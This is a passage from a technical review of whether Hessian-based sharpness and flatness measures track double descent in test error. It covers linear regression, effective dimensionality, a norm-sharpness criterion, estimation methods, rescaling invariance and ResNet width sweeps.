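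The Hessian, X′X/n, does not depend on the labels. Doubling the noise variance doubles the noise part of the error at every p but leaves the Hessian unchanged. Replacing the labels with random numbers also leaves it unchanged. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a test that rules out any measure of generalisation that takes the same value for natural and randomised labels. In linear regression, every function of the Hessian alone fails this test. Such a function could still locate the peak in a sweep of p, because the labels stay the same throughout the sweep, but it cannot show how high the peak is.

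### The nearly flat direction

One entry in the table, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, does react to the threshold, falling to zero at p = n and then rising again. Zero is the limit for large n, and with 100 examples the eigenvalue at the threshold is usually below 0.0001. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* reports the same behavior from measurements on linear regression, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue diverges at the peak because the smallest comes close to zero. How far this carries over to neural networks depends on the loss function, as a later section explains.

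The link to the error is exact. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the noise gives the estimated weights a variance of s/(nλ). Adding up the directions gives

noise part of excess error = (s/n) × (sum of 1/λ over the non-zero eigenvalues)

For n = 100 and s = 1, a direction with λ = 1 contributes 0.01 and one with λ = 0.0026 contributes 3.8. When the curvature is tiny but not zero, the training loss hardly changes as the weights move, so a little noise can move the minimum a long way. Noise has no effect along a direction with λ = 0, because the minimum-norm solution doesn't move along it. It has little effect along steep directions, because the data tightly constrain the weights there.

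The model at the threshold has the flattest constrained direction of any model in the sweep, and that direction makes its predictions very inaccurate. This is awkward for the idea that flat minima generalise better.

Linear regression also shows why the shifted-valley argument fails. That argument treats the test surface as a copy of the training surface moved slightly to one side. For standard Gaussian features, the test surface is a round bowl with curvature 1 in every direction, while the training surface near the threshold is a long, almost level trough. If the test surface had the training surface's shape, noise would raise the test loss by ½ × λ × s/(nλ) in each direction, and the λ would cancel. The total increase would climb to s/2 at the threshold and stay there, with no peak. The actual increase is half the noise part in the table. At p = 90, the argument predicts an increase of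 0.45, but the actual increase is 5.

The solution's average squared norm can also diverge at the threshold, p = n. Below the threshold it equals ‖β‖² plus the noise part, and above the threshold it equals ‖β‖²·n/p plus the noise part. Scaling the features by 1/√p multiplies the squared norm by p but does not remove the divergence. The Hessian's smallest eigenvalue marks where a peak can occur, but the norm shows whether one does because it depends on the labels. If s is zero and the model has all the right features, the smallest eigenvalue still drops to zero at the threshold, but neither the norm nor the test error goes up.

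### Effective dimensionality

Maddox, Benton and Wilson proposed another way to summarise the Hessian. The effective dimensionality of a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … is

N(z) = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

where z is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum and one much smaller than z adds almost nothing, so N is a soft count of the large eigenvalues. For the Hessian, it roughly counts the parameters that the data have determined. The idea is much older than deep learning, and statisticians also know it as degrees of freedom.

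Maddox and colleagues tested effective dimensionality on a linear model. They drew 200 labels from a standard Gaussian, made 20 informative features by adding noise to the labels, then added increasing numbers of pure noise features. The test error showed a clear double descent, and in their plot the effective dimensionality rises and falls with it. Wilson repeats the claim with a model in which every feature is a noisy copy of the label, and gives the constant as z = 1.

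Unlike the error, the Hessian's effective dimensionality N cannot peak and then fall as features are added, provided z and the scale of the features stay fixed. The matrix XX′, which holds the dot products between pairs of training examples, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as X′X. Adding a feature with values v adds the matrix vv′ to XX′, which never lowers an eigenvalue. Each term λ/(λ + z) in N grows with λ, so N can only rise or stay level, whether or not the added features are informative.

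The calculation for Gaussian features with n = 100 and z = 1 agrees. The first two columns of counts differ only in whether the loss is averaged or summed over the examples.

| Features p | N for X′X/n | N for X′X | N for the inverse of X′X | Noise part of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9 | 49.0 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 38.2 | 90.5 | 9.5 | infinite |
| 110 | 40.9 | 94.1 | 5.9 | 11.1 |
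| 200 | 58.6 | 99.0 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 1000 | 90.1 | 99.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both counts for the Hessian climb towards n = 100. Scaling the features by 1/√p does not produce a peak either. With that scaling, the count for the summed loss is 29, 38, 44 and 49 at p = 50, 100, 200 and 1000.

The effective dimensionality of the inverse matrix, by contrast, rises to a peak at p = n and then falls. Past the threshold X′X has no ordinary inverse, so the calculation inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. The result almost matches the noise part of the error at p = 50, 200 and 1000. This follows from the formulas. With z = 1, the effective dimensionality of the inverse is the sum of 1/(λ + 1) over the non-zero eigenvalues λ of X′X, and with s = 1 the noise part is the sum of 1/λ. The first sum is similar to the second, but the 1 added to each denominator keeps it finite at the threshold.

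Maddox and colleagues prove that the count for a matrix at z and the count for its inverse at 1/z add up to the rank, so when the rank is fixed, one count falls by as much as the other rises. In the Bayesian regression they consider, the inverse describes how uncertain the weights remain given the data.

Their linear-model curve therefore most likely shows the count for the inverse Hessian, although they label it as the Hessian's. This is an inference, because they give neither the constant nor the scaling for this plot. Another of their plots supports it. It plots the effective dimensionality of the same linear models against the gap between test and training error, and the models that fit the training data lie close to a straight line. With the Hessian's count, most of those models would cluster near 200, the number of examples, whatever their error.

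In another of their experiments, the Hessian's effective dimensionality does behave as expected. They fitted a Bayesian regression with 200 wave-shaped features, adding data points one at a time, up to 500. The Hessian's effective dimensionality rose towards a limit, while that of the weights' uncertainty fell.

The meaning of the result depends on whether test error follows the effective dimensionality of the Hessian or of its inverse. Wilson describes solutions with lower effective dimensionality as flatter, which is right for the Hessian. For the inverse, a low value means that few of the constrained directions are nearly flat. If test error follows the inverse's value, the linear example would show error rising with flatness, the opposite of the lesson that readers take from it. This does not settle what happens in the same paper's ResNet experiments, where the Hessian depends on the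 trained weights and its scale can change with width. The section on trained networks covers those experiments.

The Hessian's count does give the error in one linear setting. Maddox and colleagues restate a theorem about ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. If the penalty matches the true spread of the weights and the noise variance is 1, the expected error is 1 + N/n, where N is the count for XX′ at a constant set by the penalty. The theorem holds the inputs fixed, so it describes the error on fresh labels for the training inputs. With z = 1 and Gaussian features, that error climbs from about 1.5 at p = 50 to about 2 at p = 1000. It has no peak, which is consistent with the count, but it does not help locate double descent on new inputs.

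### Adding the norm to the sharpness

If the curvature alone misses the peak and the norm catches it, the two might work better together. In February 2026, Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, studied a criterion for choosing between models that fit their training data exactly. For the minimum-norm solution θ* it is

log ‖θ*‖² + (1/n) log det(XX′) − log n

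and a lower value is better. The first term measures the size of the solution. The other two make up the sharpness term. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so together they equal the average logarithm of the non-zero eigenvalues of X′X/n.

The criterion comes from a Bayesian question: how probable were these labels before the model saw them? Suppose the weights are random Gaussians with mean 0 and variance τ. The labels Xθ are then Gaussian too, with covariance τXX′. Minus the logarithm of their probability density, multiplied by 2/n, is

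log τ + (1/n) log det(XX′) + ‖θ*‖²/(nτ) + a constant

The third term appears because y′(XX′)⁻¹y, which measures how surprising the labels are, equals ‖θ*‖². The labels are most probable when τ = ‖θ*‖²/n, and substituting this value gives the criterion, up to a constant. The labels are less probable if fitting them takes large weights, or if the determinant is large, because the model then spreads probability over a wider range of possible labels.

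In the Gaussian model the two parts pull in opposite directions. With n = 100, s = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1, their approximate values are:

| Features p | Norm term | Sharpness term | Criterion | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 1.8 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.51 |
| 1000 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.01 |

The norm falls faster than the sharpness rises, so the criterion decreases along with the error. Ranking these three models by sharpness alone would reverse their order by error.

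Unlike the largest eigenvalue, the criterion does not depend on how the modeller scales the features. Dividing them by √p adds log p to the norm term and subtracts log p from the sharpness term. After this scaling, the sharpness term still rises with p, from −5.4 at p = 110 to −4.7 at p = 1000, while the largest eigenvalue of the same Hessian falls from 0.038 to 0.017. Both are reasonable measures of sharpness, but the average logarithm is sensitive to very small eigenvalues, which grow as p moves away from the threshold.

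Hu and Hodgkinson tested the criterion on eight datasets, most of them images of digits or objects and one of facial temperature readings. They turned the inputs into random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs, and increased the number of features past the threshold. For the minimum-norm solution, this lowered the norm term and raised the sharpness term on all eight datasets. The rank correlation between the criterion and the test error, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, was 1.00 on six datasets, 0.98 on a small set of digits and 0.80 on the temperature data.

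These correlations are less impressive than they look, because test error falls steadily as the model grows during a second descent, and anything else that falls steadily will rank the models in the same order. The norm term alone had a rank correlation of −1.00 with the number of features on every dataset, so it would do about as well without the sharpness term. The temperature data with polynomial features provided a harder test, with poor predictions and no steady second descent. The criterion did not fall steadily there either, and Hu and Hodgkinson report that it followed the test error.

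The trade-off also depends on the rule that picks the solution. If the rule minimises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, most weights are exactly zero. Under this rule, both terms fell as the number of features grew on all eight datasets. The determinant is the same under either rule because it depends only on the features. The difference comes from an extra volume factor in the sharpness term, which measures how far the weights can move along the flat directions before their absolute sum grows too large. A larger model therefore counts as less sharp under this rule but sharper under the minimum-norm rule, even though the features and the training loss are the same.

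The criterion is defined only where the model fits its training data exactly, so it cannot describe the first descent or the climb to the peak. For penalties that grow faster than the square of the weights, it also breaks down above a certain number of features per example, which is three when the penalty uses cubes. Hu and Hodgkinson call their support for the trade-off initial and "far from conclusive", and they have not extended the new results to neural networks.

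## How sharpness is defined, computed and compared with an error curve

In linear regression the Hessian depends only on the inputs, and random matrix theory gives its eigenvalues. A neural network's Hessian also depends on the weights at the end of training, and it is too large to store in full. With 10 million weights it has 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore reduce the curvature to a single number, or move the weights a little and record how much the loss rises. There are at least eight common ways to do this. The bowl from the first section, L = ½(100a² + b²), illustrates how they differ. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1.

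### Summaries of the Hessian

For the bowl, the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the trace is 101. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, is 100.005. The three nearly agree because one direction has almost all the curvature. Suppose instead that a network's Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and a million of 0.01. The largest eigenvalue is still 100 and the Frobenius norm is 316, but the trace is 11,000, and 10,000 of that comes from the million nearly flat directions.

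Effective dimensionality is a soft count of large eigenvalues, so it mostly measures how many directions are steep rather than how steep they are. For the bowl, with the constant z set to 1, it is 100/101 + 1/2 = 1.49, and making the steep direction ten times steeper would raise it only to 1.50. Bisla and colleagues tested this measure on artificial bowls with 100 directions. When they lowered the average eigenvalue from 100 to 1, the trace fell by a factor of 100, but effective dimensionality responded weakly (by the formula, it falls from about 99 to about 50). When they instead made a growing share of the eigenvalues tiny, it responded more than any other measure.

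The Fisher-Rao norm is θᵀHθ, where θ is the list of trained weights and H is the Hessian. It describes how the loss curves when all the weights grow or shrink in proportion. It is zero for the bowl, because the bowl's minimum is at a = b = 0. If the minimum were at a = 1 and b = 2, the norm would be 100 × 1² + 1 × 2² = 104.

### Measures that move the weights

Keskar and colleagues defined ε-sharpness as the worst rise in the loss within a small neighbourhood of the solution. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use a ball of radius ε as the neighbourhood and write it, up to a constant factor, as

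ε-sharpness = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (L(θ + δ) − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ))

where δ is the change to the weights. In the bowl, the worst move of length 0.1 runs along a and raises the loss by 0.5. The denominator is 1 there, but it matters for a network that has not fitted its training data. If the training loss is 1, the same rise counts half as much.

Bisla and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity. They find the largest radius R within which the loss rises by no more than a fixed limit of 0.1, and report 1/R. For the bowl, R is 0.045 and 1/R is 22. Their number grows with the square root of the largest eigenvalue.

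The low-pass filter measure is the average training loss after adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. The name comes from signal processing, because this averaging removes fine detail from the loss surface. In the bowl with σ = 0.1, the average is 0.505. Because the measure averages the loss itself rather than the increase in loss caused by the noise, it mixes sharpness with how well the network fits. A narrow network with a training loss of 1 and a perfectly flat surface would score 1, while a network that fits its data exactly would need to be in a steep valley to score as high.

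PAC-Bayes bounds limit the expected loss on new data of a network with noise added to its weights. The bound is tighter when more noise can be added without raising the training loss much. The sharpness measure based on these bounds is 1/σ², where σ is the largest noise level that raises the average training error by no more than 0.1. For the bowl, using loss in place of error, the average rise is ½ × σ² × 101. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives σ = 0.0445 and 1/σ² = 505.

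Published versions of this measure differ in ways that matter for double descent. Bisla and colleagues multiply 1/σ² by the squared distance between the final and starting weights, so their measure can rise just because the weights moved further. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) requires the perturbed network's training error, rather than the increase in that error, to stay at or below 0.1. With 20% label noise, a network that has not memorised the wrong labels exceeds that limit even without perturbation, so the measure is undefined for the narrowest networks in the sweep.

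| Measure | Formula | Value for the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ₁ | 100 |
| Trace | λ₁ + λ₂ + … | 101 |
| Frobenius norm | √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) | 100.005 |
| Effective dimensionality, z = 1 | sum of λ/(λ + z) | 1.49 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | θᵀHθ | 0 |
| ε-sharpness, radius 0.1 | worst rise ÷ (1 + L) | 0.5 |
| Low-pass filter, σ = 0.1 | average loss under noise | 0.505 |
| PAC-Bayes noise tolerance | 1/σ² at an average rise of 0.1 | 505 |

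Noise with a fixed σ moves the weights of a larger network further. The typical distance is σ times the square root of the number of weights, so with σ = 0.01 it is about 1 for 10,000 weights and 32 for 10 million. Maddox and colleagues point out that σ therefore has to shrink as networks grow, which makes 1/σ² increase with model size.

The worst-case and average measures also behave differently away from a minimum. For small moves, the slope of the loss cancels out of the average, because noise pushes uphill as often as downhill. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the slope does affect the worst case. If training in the bowl stops at a = 0.01 and b = 0, the worst rise within a radius of 0.01 is 0.015, three times the rise from the bottom, although the curvature is the same at both points. A worst-case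 measure plotted against epochs therefore partly reflects the size of the gradient.

Real loss surfaces are not quadratic bowls, so measured sharpness can depend on how far the weights move. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, trained image networks under many settings and kept those with a small training loss. They then took pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and a smaller weight norm, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap. For a 13-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this happened in 61% of pairs when sharpness was the trace and 59% when it was the largest eigenvalue, both worse than chance. When they replaced the curvature at the solution with the change in loss over large moves, scaled to the size of each weight, the rates fell to 3.0% and 5.6%. However,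 no measure they tried explained generalisation well in one type of wide ResNet.

### Estimating sharpness in a large network

The software that computes gradients for training can also multiply the Hessian by any vector v without building the matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result. This takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Almost every Hessian measure relies on these Hessian-vector products.

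Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication stretches the steep directions most, so the vector turns towards the steepest one. In the bowl, starting from (0.6, 0.8), the curvature along the vector is 36.6. One multiplication gives (60, 0.8), where the curvature along the vector is 99.98. Convergence is much slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close together.

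The Lanczos method starts from the same sequence of products but keeps all of them, and it finds the best estimates of several eigenvalues within the space they span. Maddox and colleagues compute 100 eigenvalues this way and sum their contributions to the effective dimensionality. They argue that the remaining eigenvalues are mostly close to zero and add little, but whether they add little depends on how many there are. For the hypothetical Hessian with ten eigenvalues of 100 and a million of 0.01, the 100 largest give an effective dimensionality of 10.8 at z = 1, while all of them together give about 9,900. A sum over 100 eigenvalues also can't exceed 100, however many directions the data constrain.

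Hutchinson's method estimates the trace without computing any eigenvalues. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computes vᵀHv, which equals the trace on average. Rotating the bowl by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it. Each draw then gives either 200 or 2, and the average is 101. The Frobenius norm can be estimated similarly, since the squared length of Hv, averaged over Gaussian vectors v, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

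The low-pass filter measure requires no derivatives. Computing it means adding noise to the weights, evaluating the loss, and averaging over many draws. In the bowl with σ = 0.1, the loss has a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 across draws, so averaging 100 draws leaves a standard error of about 0.07. Computing the PAC-Bayes measure means repeating this at different noise levels, halving the range of σ each time until the average rise in loss is close to 0.1.

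Worst-case measures require a search for the move that raises the loss most. Andriushchenko and colleagues use gradient ascent inside the allowed region and find that 20 steps are usually enough. They also split the training data into batches of 256 and search for the worst move on each batch separately. An incomplete search can only underestimate the sharpness. Bisla and colleagues use less computation by stepping only along the gradient of the full training loss, which may not be the direction of highest curvature. If training in the bowl stops at a = 0.001 and b = 1, the gradient is (0.1, 1) and the curvature along it is about 2, while the highest curvature is 100.

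### The same function with different sharpness

Consider a network with two weights in a row that outputs uvx for an input x. If the only training example has the input 1 and the target 1, the loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give uv = 1, so the two networks make identical predictions for every input. At any minimum with uv = 1, the Hessian has v² and u² on the diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v², so its trace is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second.

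| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, and largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Effective dimensionality, z = 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Worst rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average rise, σ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

Dinh and colleagues showed that this happens in ordinary networks. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs of such a network unchanged. They proved that, for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, this kind of rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deep networks it can make many eigenvalues large at once. They interpret Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around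 a minimum. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima are equally flat by this measure.

In the two-weight example, rescaling can make the solution sharper without limit but can't bring the trace below 2. This lower limit rises as weights are added to the chain. If the loss is ½(product of the weights − 1)², the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is the sum of 1/w² over the weights w, and its lowest possible value is the number of weights. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses a similar product of weights to explain why its lower bound on sharpness grows in proportion to depth. A deeper network can therefore have a larger eigenvalue than a shallower one that computes the same function, even when both are as flat as they can be.

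How much this matters in practice depends on whether training produces lopsided weights. Cheng and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, may keep the layers balanced. In the example, the penalty is proportional to u² + v², which is also the trace, so it favours the flattest weights. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that effective dimensionality changes under rescaling, and compare only models with the same parameterisation.

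### Balancing the weights and scaling the moves

Balancing the weights before measuring sharpness removes the ambiguity. Bisla and colleagues divide the weights of each filter by their norm and then multiply the signal by that norm, which is held constant and doesn't count as a weight. This changed the loss of a trained ResNet18 by less than 0.1%, so the network computes practically the same function. In the two-weight example, (10, 0.1) becomes (1, 1) and the traces agree.

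Adaptive sharpness leaves the weights alone and scales the moves instead. A weight of 10 may move ten times as far as a weight of 1. The average version uses Gaussian noise whose standard deviation for each weight is ρ times that weight's size, and the worst-case version limits the length of the list of relative changes δ/w. For small ρ, the average rise is

½ρ² × (sum over the weights of w² × the matching diagonal entry of H)

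The sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 100 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 at (10, 0.1). When a rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it also multiplies the allowed move by c, so the sum stays the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this also holds for the main rescalings in ResNets and vision transformers, without balancing the network first. The magnitude-aware version of the PAC-Bayes measure uses nearly the same noise, with a small constant added so that weights near zero still move.

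Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier's score for one example is a single weight w, and its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Raising w from 5 to 10 changes no predicted label, but the adaptive curvature, w² times the second derivative of the loss, falls from 0.166 to 0.0045. A network therefore looks flatter as it grows more confident after fitting its data. Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with this by dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

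Rescaling is only one way to write the same function with different weights. Dinh and colleagues point out that any smooth change of variables alters the curvature, and that a careful choice of variables can make one minimum flatter than another without changing either function. Correcting for scale does not determine which variables to use.

Sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling have had mixed success. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recount that these measures revived the case for flatness after 2017. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, likewise reports that they made the link between sharpness and test error more robust, but that in large comparisons no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness had a near-zero or negative correlation with test error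 across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

### Comparing a sharpness curve with an error curve

The simplest test of whether sharpness tracks test error is whether the two peak at the same model size or epoch. Even if they do, sharpness may not match the rest of the error curve. Training error can also roughly locate the peak, without any curvature calculation, because test error tends to peak near the point where training error reaches zero. A sharpness peak at that point therefore adds little information unless sharpness also indicates how high the error peak is or how far the error falls afterwards.

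Rank correlation uses the whole sweep. Kendall's coefficient takes every pair of models and checks whether the one with the higher sharpness also has the higher test error:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table below gives made-up results for five networks, from narrowest to widest. The last column is a second measure that falls with each increase in width.

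| Network | Test error (%) | Sharpness | Falling measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 47 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 1 |

Past the narrowest network, test error and sharpness both peak at network 3. But they rank only six of the ten pairs of networks in the same order and four in the opposite order, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Three of those four pairs include network 1, which is too small to fit the data and therefore has both low sharpness and high test error. Without network 1, τ is 0.67, and without networks 1 and 2 it is 1. So τ depends heavily on where the sweep starts.

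The falling measure has no peak, but its coefficient is still 0.8 because it orders only one pair, networks 2 and 3, differently from the error. Hu and Hodgkinson's high correlations had the same weakness. A measure can also have a low coefficient even when its peak matches the error's.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warn against drawing conclusions from changes in one or two training settings, such as width, because the setting may cause both the change in the measure and the change in generalisation. They trained more than 10,000 networks with seven settings varied, computed Kendall's coefficient within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results. In their example, a measure based only on network depth scores 0.362 by the ordinary coefficient and 0.11 by this average. A double-descent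 sweep varies a single setting, so it can't use this averaging across settings. The peak in the error curve still offers some protection, because a measure that only rises or only falls with width can't reproduce it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks that share a loss surface, a condition that allows sweeps over epochs but not over width.

Some studies use Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line and so can change when a quantity is put on a logarithmic scale. Maddox and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between test loss and the path norm, a measure of the total weight along all routes through a network, for ResNet18s of different widths. Taking the logarithm of the path norm raised the correlation to 0.94. Kendall's coefficient would be the same in both cases, because a logarithm doesn't change the order of the values.

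The most demanding test of a sharpness measure is predicting the error curve from training data alone. Jiang and colleagues require that a measure be computed without a validation set. To meet that standard in a double-descent sweep, a researcher would have to fix the measure, its constants (z, σ or the radius) and the range of models before seeing any test error, then predict the size where the error will peak and the sizes that will do better. Choosing the constant that gives the best match afterwards uses the test data indirectly. Bisla and colleagues avoid this by choosing σ = 0.01 from how much the noise raises the training loss. Maddox and colleagues compute their correlations only over models with a training loss below 0.1, a rule that also needs no test data but excludes the first descent and much of the climb to the peak.

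Plots can also make a match look better than it is. In some of their comparisons, Maddox and colleagues standardize each measure and the test error to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before plotting them together. The plots then show whether the curves have similar shapes, but not what test error a given sharpness implies.

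## Sharpness of trained networks as width increases

Two groups, Maddox and colleagues in 2020 and Bisla and colleagues in 2022, trained ResNet18 at many widths and compared its sharpness with its test error at each. The standard network has width k = 64. Each group found measures that rise and fall with the double-descent curve, but they disagree about effective dimensionality. When Bisla's group trained a much larger set of networks on clean labels, the measure that had matched the curve best put most widths in the wrong order.

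### Two sweeps that found a match

Bisla's group trained ResNet18s of widths up to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, running Adam for 4,000 epochs, conditions known to give a clear peak in error. They then compared several sharpness measures with validation error. Six followed the error curve: the largest eigenvalue, Frobenius norm and trace of the Hessian, ε-sharpness, the Fisher-Rao norm and the low-pass filter measure. The last, which averages the training loss over Gaussian noise in the weights, followed it most closely. Effective dimensionality and the PAC-Bayes measure are not among the six.

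The low-pass filter measure had an advantage unrelated to sharpness, because the average it reports includes the training loss. With 20% label noise and ten classes, a network that has learned every true label but fitted no wrong ones reaches its lowest average cross-entropy, 0.94, by giving the true label a probability of 0.8 and each other label about 0.02. A network that interpolates the training data has a loss near zero. The measure therefore falls by about 1 or more from the narrowest to the widest networks even if their loss surfaces are equally flat, and test error also falls between those widths.

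Including training loss makes it harder for the measure to follow test error on the climb to the peak, because training loss falls there while test error rises. For small weight changes, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the loss by the trace divided by 20,000, so the trace would have to rise by about 10,000 to offset a drop of 0.5 in training loss. If the measure still rises with test error there, the networks are becoming more sensitive to noise. The largest eigenvalue, the trace and the Frobenius norm don't include training loss, so it can't account for their match with the test error curve.

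Maddox's group used a training setup closer to everyday practice. They trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic gradient descent for 200 epochs, a twentieth as long as Bisla's runs, and began lowering the learning rate halfway through. They used a little weight decay and augmented the data with random crops and mirror images. They turned off this augmentation for the Hessian and estimated about 100 of its largest eigenvalues with 100 steps of the Lanczos method.

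As width increased, test loss fell, rose and fell again. Effective dimensionality followed test loss closely only on the right-hand side of this curve, where training loss was near zero. In that region, effective dimensionality was high for networks that could barely fit the data and fell as they widened. Narrower networks that can't fit their data have high test loss but low effective dimensionality, because the data determine few of their parameter directions. Maddox's group therefore claim only that, between two models with the same training error, the one with lower effective dimensionality is preferable.

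In linear regression with a fixed feature scale, the Hessian's effective dimensionality can't fall as features are added. This need not hold for a deep network, because widening it changes every trained weight and therefore the features its last layer receives. With cross-entropy, the curvature also depends on how confident the network has become. Preliminary experiments by Maddox's group with two related matrices, the Fisher information matrix and the neural tangent kernel, gave similar results on double descent, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on using the Hessian.

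They then compared effective dimensionality with other measures on the ResNet18s with a training loss below 0.1. One of these measures, the path norm, does not involve curvature. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Measure | Clean CIFAR-100, test loss | Clean CIFAR-100, test error | 20% label noise, test loss | 20% label noise, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
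| PAC-Bayes | −0.84 | −0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| PAC-Bayes, magnitude-aware | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Path norm | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Logarithm of path norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Maddox's group conclude that effective dimensionality is the better guide overall. That holds when it is compared with the path norm in its usual form, but mostly not when it is compared with the path norm's logarithm. They ran three comparisons with the logarithm (the two in the table and one on convolutional networks of varying width and depth), each measuring correlation with test loss, test error and the generalisation gap. The logarithm has the higher correlation in six of the nine cases, including all three with label noise.

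They discount the measure computed from the weights alone because it is very sensitive to which models are compared and offers no intuition about why a model should do well. Both objections are reasonable, but the measure did about as well as the curvature, which suggests the test was easy. The cut-off at a training loss of 0.1 keeps mainly networks at or beyond the peak, where any measure that falls steadily with width will correlate with the test loss.

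Their networks of varying width and depth are a somewhat harder test because parameter count alone doesn't predict the result. Wide, shallow networks had low training loss but high test loss and high effective dimensionality, while deeper networks had lower test loss and lower effective dimensionality. Effective dimensionality had a correlation of 0.95 with test error, compared with 0.94 for the logarithm of the path norm.

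On a toy problem, sorting points on two interleaved spirals, the networks were small enough to compute every eigenvalue. With three hidden layers of one to 30 units, test error and effective dimensionality both fell as the width grew. Because test error had no peak, this experiment doesn't test whether effective dimensionality tracks double descent over width. With 20 units per layer and a growing number of layers, test loss and effective dimensionality both showed clear double descent, which supports the measure over depth.

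### Clean labels and a correlation with the wrong sign

The clearest conflict is within the Bisla paper. Besides the noisy sweep, Bisla et al. trained 2,916 ResNet18s without label noise, under many combinations of training settings, and computed the Kendall rank correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap. The low-pass filter measure had a correlation of 0.61 over all settings but −0.76 over widths from 32 to 64, where it ordered 88% of pairs wrongly. Over the same widths, the trace had a correlation of 0.16 and the largest eigenvalue 0.07, which is barely better than chance.

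So wider networks are sharper by the measure that best followed the double-descent curve, in a range where they generalise better. Four differences between the two experiments might explain this.

On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNet18s of Nakkiran and colleagues showed only a plateau in test error near the interpolation threshold, so sharpness had no peak to track. Widths of 32 to 64 are well beyond that threshold. A measure can also rank most of a sweep correctly while reversing the order of the widest networks, because they make up few of the pairs. In a sweep of 16 widths with five at 32 or above, those five account for 10 of the 120 pairs, and getting all ten wrong would lower an otherwise perfect Kendall coefficient only to 0.83. The two results are therefore compatible, but this doesn't explain why the order is reversed rather than random, and the measure is still unreliable in the range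 that contains the standard network.

The difference in targets explains less. The noisy sweep used validation error, while the clean networks were evaluated on the generalisation gap. If both are measured as error rates, the gap equals the test error for a network with zero training error, so the choice of target should hardly matter at these widths. It matters for narrow networks, which have a high error and a small gap. The low-pass filter measure includes the training loss, which would make it a better predictor of the error and a worse predictor of the gap for these networks.

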